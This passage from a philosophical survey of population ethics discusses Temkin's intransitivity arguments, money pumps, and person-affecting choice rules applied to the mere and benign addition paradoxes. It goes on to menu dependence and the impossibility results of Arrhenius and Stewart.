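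One of Temkin's examples is a case of benign addition, though he doesn't use the term. Ten billion people live at level 1,000. They could settle another ten billion people on a new planet at level 800, and trade with that planet would raise the original people to 1,100. Temkin expects most of us to call this an improvement, and it is one on the narrow view too. Alternatively, the original people could make sacrifices to put the same settlers on a better planet, which would leave the settlers at 1,100 and the original people at 800. On the narrow view, this is worse than having no settlers, because the original people lose 200 units each. But the sacrifice outcome is as good as the trading outcome, since the same people exist in both and the two groups have only swapped levels. The trading outcome is therefore better than having no settlers, which is better than the sacrifice outcome, yet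 the trading outcome isn't better than the sacrifice outcome.

If the settlers on the better planet were at 1,101, the sacrifice would be better than the trading outcome, just as Z is better than A+, and the cycle would be complete. Everyone in this case has an excellent life, so the problem doesn't depend on lives barely worth living.

Temkin also has an argument involving only one person. Suppose you will have a very long life with fifteen mosquito bites a month, and you must add either two years of excruciating torture or one more bite a month. Temkin has asked thousands of people which they would choose, and he estimates that well over 95% choose the extra bite, however long the life. But a similar majority would choose a pain over a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. A series of such choices leads from the torture to the extra bite, so transitivity implies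 that the torture is better. Huemer's doubts about our grasp of large numbers apply here too, since the mildest pain must last an extremely long time.

Temkin used to conclude from such cases that "better than" isn't transitive. He now says only that several attractive beliefs cannot all be true, and that transitivity is one of those we might give up.

### Replies to Temkin

Michael Weber replied that we should reject the comparative view of equality, on which the same inequality can matter in one comparison and not in another. This is a problem for Temkin's account of mere addition, but the cycle between A, A+ and Z doesn't rely on inequality being bad. Alastair Norcross raised an objection more relevant to the cycle, arguing that the person-affecting principle, though plausible, fails in exactly the cases where Temkin's argument relies on it.

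Temkin admits that the narrow view is implausible in many cases, including those where our choice determines who will exist, but he thinks it matters in others. He imagines an infinite series of people at levels −1, −2, −3 and so on, and another at −11, −12, −13 and so on. The first series seems better. But suppose that the first contains everyone in the second, each ten units worse off, plus twenty further people with bad lives. Now the second series seems better, although the levels in each series haven't changed.

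This is a good reason to care who the people are when populations are infinite, but it is less convincing for A, A+ and Z. In a finite version of Temkin's example, making everyone worse off and adding twenty bad lives would also lower total welfare, so we wouldn't need the narrow view to explain our verdict. Ross (2015), in *Rethinking the person-affecting principle*, argues that all of Temkin's formulations of the view face serious problems, and proposes a replacement meant to keep their spirit.

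Dancy (2005) makes a different criticism in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, that Temkin confuses how an outcome came about with what it is being compared with. If the inequality in A+ is harmless because of how it arose, it is harmless in every comparison and doesn't threaten transitivity. Only a dependence on the alternative does. The narrow view's cycle does involve such a dependence, because the added people's lives in Z count only if those people also exist in the alternative.

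### Money pumps and combined outcomes

Some philosophers, including John Broome, think transitivity is part of what "better than" means. Temkin grants that we can use the words that way. But he thinks it matters more which outcome we have most reason to prefer, impartially and given everything relevant to comparing the two. Whether this relation is transitive, he thinks, can't be settled by the meaning of a word.

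One of Huemer's two arguments for transitivity is the money pump. In this argument, someone prefers A+ to A, Z to A+, and A to Z, and is choosing between plans before any of the added people exist. She starts with A and pays a little each time to switch to A+, then to Z, then back to A. She ends up with her original plan and less money, and could repeat the cycle.

She could reply that it isn't always rational to choose the better of two options. Huemer notes that several philosophers have questioned whether it is, but says that none gives a reason for doubt that doesn't already assume intransitivity. She could also foresee the trades and refuse the last one, but then she would be keeping Z while believing that A is better. As Handfield argues in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, resisting the pump will almost certainly require her to choose against her preferences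 at some point. Someone who merely finds some options incomparable can avoid the pump without doing so, for example by keeping what they have whenever neither option is better.

Huemer's other argument combines outcomes. Suppose that J is better than K, K is better than L, L is better than M, and M is better than J, and that none of them affects the value of the others. J and L together should be better than K and M together, because J is better than K and L is better than M. But K is better than L and M is better than J, so K and M together should also be better than J and L together, which contradicts the first conclusion.

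Temkin can't avoid the problem by saying that each combination is better than the other, because he accepts in *Reply to Horta* (2014) that this is impossible within a single context. He could instead argue that we can't always judge combinations by comparing their parts, because different factors might matter when we compare the wholes.

A defender of the narrow view can also reply that the original people can't be at level 100 and level 3 in the same world, so A and Z can't both be parts of one combination. We could try using copies of the populations instead, with different people in each of three distant galaxies. If we choose A+ over A in the first galaxy, Z over A+ in the second and A over Z in the third, then each choice is an improvement according to the narrow view. Yet the universe ends up with one A, one A+ and one Z, just as it would if we had made the opposite choice each time.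 This isn't a contradiction, because different people are in the better positions, but it means ranking one universe above another when both contain the same numbers of people at the same levels.

Giving up transitivity may not be enough, since *Population paradoxes without transitivity* proves related results without it. Handfield doubts that a cycle like this one violates transitivity. He takes transitivity to be a requirement on how we rank outcomes within one fixed set of options. But the verdicts that A+ beats A, Z beats A+, and A beats Z each concern a choice between only two options. None of them determines how A, A+ and Z rank when all three are available.

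## Choosing when all three populations are possible

If we can bring about any of the three populations, the narrow view's cycle gives us no way to choose, because each population ranks below one of the others. Suppose the original people are alive now, and our choice determines how well their lives go and whether the added people ever exist. Person-affecting rules then give conflicting verdicts on all three populations.

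| Rule | Choice from A, A+ and Z |
|---|---|
| Count only people who will exist whatever we choose | A+ |
| Dasgupta's two-step rule | A |
| Meacham's harm minimisation | A |
| Weak actualism | Z |
| Thomas's 2023 view | Z |

### Rules that choose A+ or A

The simplest rule counts only the interests of necessary people, meaning those who will exist whatever we choose. Here they are the original people, who do best in A+. The rule fits the view that we have no reason to create people for their own sake, but choosing A+ leaves 99 million people at level 1 when they could have been at 3. It is also strange that these people's interests don't count just because we could prevent their existence. If A were impossible, they would exist whatever we chose, so their interests would count and the rule would pick Z over A+.

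A rule based on the work of the economist Partha Dasgupta first eliminates any option that is worse than another with the same number of people. This removes A+, because Z is better. The rule then picks whichever remaining option is best for the necessary people, which is A. The reasoning is that if we create the added people, we ought to treat them fairly, as Z does, but if we don't create them, there is nobody to treat unfairly. Choosing A means that the original people each give up the one unit they would have gained in A+, but that sacrifice is theirs to make.

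Adding one person to Z changes this result. No two options then have the same number of people, so the first step eliminates nothing and the rule picks A+, even though A+ is no fairer than before. We could repair the rule by eliminating an option whenever another has both a higher total and a higher average. The enlarged Z still has a higher total and average than A+, while A+ has only a higher total than A, so the rule eliminates A+ and picks A. Requiring unanimity across a range of critical levels could also work. Either repair might also help when we don't know how many people will exist, since we could compare expected values.

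Neither repair helps if the original people have more to gain from A+. If they rise to 200 rather than 101, as in Parfit's 2016 example, Z still has the higher total, so the rule still eliminates A+ and picks A. Each of the original people misses out on another 100 units because Z is available, even though nobody is going to choose it, and the added people gain nothing.

In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham proposes that we minimise harm. The harm an option does to someone is the amount by which their welfare in it falls short of the highest welfare they would have in any available option, where never existing counts as zero welfare. Only people who exist in an option can suffer harm in it. An option is permissible if no other option does less total harm.

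| Option | Shortfall of each original person | Shortfall of each added person | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | None, as they don't exist | 1 million |
| A+ | 0 | 2 | 198 million |
| Z | 98 | 0 | 98 million |

So the rule picks A. If Z is impossible, the added people can't be above level 1, and choosing A+ does no harm. Choosing A still does 1 million units of harm, so the rule picks A+.

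Meacham also pairs people across outcomes, even when they are different individuals. If a girl could have a child at 14 or a different child with a better life at 21, the rule treats the two children as one child who would be better off being born later. Some choices can therefore count as wrong even though they are worse for nobody in particular. The pairing doesn't change the table, because the original people already exist and the added people are the same in A+ and Z.

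### Menu dependence

Meacham's rule is menu-dependent, which means that its ranking of two options can change when a third becomes available. Under the rule, A+ is better than A when those are the only options, but A is better than A+ when Z is also possible. This violates contraction consistency, the principle that if one option is better than another in a larger set, it must still be better when we remove other options.

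Some menu dependence is hard to deny, at least for acts. Parfit imagines that you can save a stranger's arm by making a great sacrifice. Doing so would be admirable, but doing nothing would be permissible. If the same sacrifice could instead save both of the stranger's arms, saving only one would be wrong, though doing nothing would still be permissible. The option of saving both arms therefore makes saving one a worse choice than doing nothing.

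Meacham argues that menu dependence is a strength in population ethics. In mere addition, it seems permissible to choose either A or A+, obligatory to choose the levelled population over A+, and obligatory to choose A over the levelled population. If these verdicts can't change when all three options are available, then every option is wrong. So anyone who keeps all three verdicts and thinks that some option must be permissible has to accept menu dependence. Benign addition requires more menu dependence than mere addition, because adding Z as an option reverses a verdict instead of breaking a tie, as the levelled population does between A and A+.

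Meacham's rule has an odd implication in a case he credits to James Patten. We can create nobody, two people at levels 5 and 10, or the same two people at 6 and 9. Whichever way we create the two people, one of them falls a unit short of their best level, so the rule requires us to create nobody. Meacham replies that we find this odd because we tacitly rely on contraction consistency. Either way of creating the two people would be permissible if the only alternative were creating nobody, so we assume that both remain permissible when all three options are available.

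That may be where the intuition comes from, but the verdict is still hard to accept. Both people would have good lives, and the only objection is that we can't give each of them their best one. The problem gets worse on a larger scale, because almost any future with new people will leave many of them below the best level they could have had in some other available future, while creating no new people avoids this. The rule therefore counts against creating good lives even when nobody would suffer.

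### Rules that choose Z

According to weak actualism, which Caspar Hare has discussed, an option is permissible if no alternative is better for the people who would exist if we chose it. A fails this test because the original people do better in A+. A+ fails because Z is better for the 100 million people in A+, taken together. Z passes because, if never existing counts as zero, the added people gain more from it than the original people lose. The rule is appealing because the people who will actually exist are the ones we will have to justify our choice to.

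On Teruji Thomas's 2023 view, one option beats another only if it has higher total welfare and does less harm when just those two are compared. We may choose any option that no available option beats. A+ beats A because it does no harm, while A does 1 million units, and it has twice the total welfare. Z beats A+ because it does 98 million units of harm, while A+ does 198 million, and it has a higher total. Neither A nor Z beats the other, since A does less harm but Z has the higher total, so Z is the only unbeaten option.

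Both of these views would permit A if A+ were impossible, but they forbid A when A+ is possible, even though they forbid A+ as well. It's not obvious that an impermissible option should rule out one that would otherwise be permissible. Dasgupta's rule avoids ruling out A in this way because it eliminates A+ before comparing A with Z.

Both views also allow gains to the added people to outweigh terrible losses to the original people. Suppose that in Z the original people were at −100 and the added people at 5. The total would be 395 million, and both views would require us to choose Z over A and A+. Similarly, they could require us to kill everyone now alive and replace them with much happier artificial minds.

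### Why an unchosen option might matter

Roberts (2017), in *Modal Ethics*, defends menu dependence with a case of benign addition that she calls "Addition Plus". In the first world, the original people are at wellbeing level 10. In the second, they are at 11, and additional people exist at 1. If only these two worlds are possible, the first seems worse. But if there is also a third world where everyone is at 6, the additional people in the second world are five units worse off than they could have been.

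Roberts holds that a loss matters morally only in a world where the person who suffers it exists. The additional people's loss in the second world therefore counts against that world, while their loss from never existing in the first world doesn't count against the first. So the first world may not be worse than the second, and choosing it may be permissible or even obligatory. She thinks this refutes weak actualism, which judges the first world without considering how its alternatives treat people who don't exist in it. Only accessible alternatives matter, meaning those that people could bring about without magic. A doctor who has to amputate a child's leg to save her life hasn't made the world worse just because a miracle would have saved the leg too.

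This might look inconsistent, since the same world seems to be better or worse depending on what else was possible. Roberts proposes an "accessibility axiom" to make our descriptions exact enough to avoid contradiction. According to Meacham, she suggested in earlier work that a world chosen from two options is a different outcome from the otherwise identical world chosen from three. But if we describe outcomes this way, the same outcome never appears in two menus, so contraction consistency rules nothing out. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why the menu should matter.

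In *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, Frick (2014) offers an explanation. He thinks that one available outcome is better than another just when, and because, we would have more reason overall to bring it about if we knew all the facts. Since our reasons can depend on what else we could do, whether one outcome is better than another can depend on this too. He holds that we have no reason to create people merely because their lives would be good, but that if we do create them, we have reasons to treat them well.

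Frick applies this only to mere addition. If the extra people are going to exist, he argues, we should choose the levelled outcome. Given that, we should not bring them into existence, because levelling makes the original people worse off and the extra people's good lives give us no reason to create them. He therefore ranks A best, the levelled population second, and A+ worst.

The same questions give the order A, Z, A+ in Huemer's case. Our verdicts still form a cycle across different sets of options, but Frick considers that harmless because we never face those choices at the same time, whereas a cycle within one set would leave us with no defensible choice.

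Frick's account requires the added people's complaint against A+ to outweigh the original people's gain. This is plausible when the gain is one unit and less so when it is a hundred. It is least helpful when nobody is choosing. For example, we can ask whether it would have been better if a natural disaster had left one population rather than another, but it is unclear which set of options should determine the answer.

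### From better outcomes to right acts

David Boonin-Vail (1996) tries to solve the paradox by asking which population we should choose rather than which is best. We can say that choosing A+ is no worse than choosing A if those are the only options, but worse if we could also choose the levelled population. Stated this way, our beliefs no longer conflict. He thinks the original paradox about outcomes then loses its moral importance.

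Parfit agrees that these beliefs about choices are consistent, but replies that this doesn't show they are true. We still need a reason to think that choosing the levelled population would be worse than choosing A. The obvious reason is that its outcome would be worse, but the paradox gives us reason to doubt that. We also can't defend choosing A by claiming that it would be worse for nobody. Using up the world's resources might be worse for nobody, if it changed who was born later, but that wouldn't make it acceptable.

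Boonin-Vail has a fallback for mere addition, where the argument shows at most that the levelled population is not worse than A. He infers that A is at least as good and might be better, so we should choose A. Parfit answers with his Second Paradox, a case of benign addition whose conclusion is that the larger population is *better*. Someone who still defends choosing A would then have to say that it is wrong to bring about the better outcome. Parfit accepts that this can be true, for instance when doing so would violate someone's rights, but points out that there is no such rule against having more than two children.

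In Huemer's case, choosing Z over A would leave each of the original people 97 units worse off, and we might object that it is wrong to impose such large losses on existing people. But this objection wouldn't apply if everyone in all three populations were yet to be born.

In *Population paradoxes without transitivity*, Arrhenius takes Boonin-Vail's side on this point. We could justify choosing A over Z simply by saying that everyone in A has an excellent life, while everyone in Z has a life barely worth living. This can be a good reason when A and Z are the only options, even if it isn't decisive in every other choice. But he doesn't think that moving from outcomes to acts solves the paradox.

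### Rendall's explanation

Rendall (2012), in *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons*, gives a different reason for ranking A+ below A. Writing about mere addition, he thinks A is better than the levelled population because one good life is worth more than any number of mediocre ones. But once the extra people exist, he thinks we can't refuse to help them for the sake of a few others, so levelling becomes the better choice. A+ is therefore worse than A because its inequality makes it better to move to a population that is worse than A. He compares this to a foolish promise, which can be bad because it makes your best option worse than what you would otherwise have done.

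Rendall says that A+ is worse only while levelling is possible. If we could never help the extra people, there would be nothing wrong with creating them. His view is therefore menu-dependent too, but it doesn't rely on the extra people having a complaint. He objects to A+ because of what it leads to. That makes sense if we would go on to level, but it is less convincing in a single choice among three final outcomes, where no levelling would follow A+.

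Rendall later gave up this solution. In the version accepted by the *Journal of Philosophy*, he holds that A+ is at least as good as A, the levelled population is better than A+, and A is better than the levelled population. He accepts that this ranking is intransitive and says he has explained the paradox rather than solved it.

### The limits of menu dependence

Arrhenius proves two results that apply directly to benign addition and don't assume transitivity. One, about the goodness of outcomes, assumes that the addition step and the levelling step are improvements, that some population of very happy people is better than any population with very low welfare, and that every set of populations contains at least one that isn't worse than any other in the set. These assumptions contradict each other when applied to A, A+ and Z, because the first two imply that each population is worse than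 one of the others. Frick can avoid the contradiction by denying that A+ is better than A when Z is also available.

The other result concerns right and wrong acts, and adds a fourth option. In Huemer's case, this could be D, in which all 100 million people are at level 4. Arrhenius's conditions apply to any choice that includes the relevant options:

1. Choosing Z is wrong, because everyone could be better off in D.
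2. If choosing Z is wrong, so is choosing A+, which has the same people but more inequality and a lower average.
3. If choosing A+ is wrong, so is choosing A, because the original people are better off in A+ and the added lives are worth living.
4. If choosing A is wrong, so is choosing D, because life in A is excellent and life in D is barely worth living.

Every option is now wrong, which contradicts Arrhenius's assumption that at least one must be permissible. This impossibility theorem doesn't rely on ranking outcomes independently of the situation, so Meacham can't dismiss it on that ground, as he does others. His rule picks A, as does Dasgupta's, so both reject step 3. Weak actualism and Thomas's view pick D and reject step 4. Counting only necessary people leads to choosing A+ and rejecting step 2.

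Rejecting step 3 seems reasonable if the unfairness of A+ is no reason to avoid A. Arrhenius accepts that this condition is questionable, and may not be sensitive enough to the other options. But he says a similar contradiction follows if we replace it with two conditions that are much harder to deny. Roughly, the first is that there is some number of horrible lives that it would be wrong to add when we could add good lives instead. The second is that it would be wrong to give one person a tiny benefit rather than a vast number of people a very large one. So menu dependence about benign addition doesn't remove the wider problem.

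Rush Stewart has shown that the mere addition paradox also persists if our choices must be path-independent. Path independence requires that if we divide our options into groups, choose from each group, and then choose among the selected options, the result doesn't depend on the grouping. The pairwise verdicts about benign addition violate this requirement. If we start with A and A+, we choose A+ and then Z over A+, but if we start with A+ and Z, we choose Z and then A over Z. Mere addition leads to a similar conflict. Starting with A+ and Z leaves only A, but starting with A and Z leaves a tie between A and A+.

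A defender can reply that path independence is too strong a requirement. We will have something to choose as long as the comparisons within each set of options contain no cycles. Thomas's view meets this standard, because Z beats A+, A+ beats A, and neither A nor Z beats the other. Frick's ranking meets it too. We just have to consider all the options together rather than eliminate them in stages.

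That is harder when options appear over time. Suppose levelling is impossible today, so someone following Dasgupta's or Meacham's rule chooses A+ over A. If levelling becomes possible tomorrow, when the added people already exist, the same rule will require her to choose Z. She will end up with Z, although she would have chosen A if she had known about all three options from the start.
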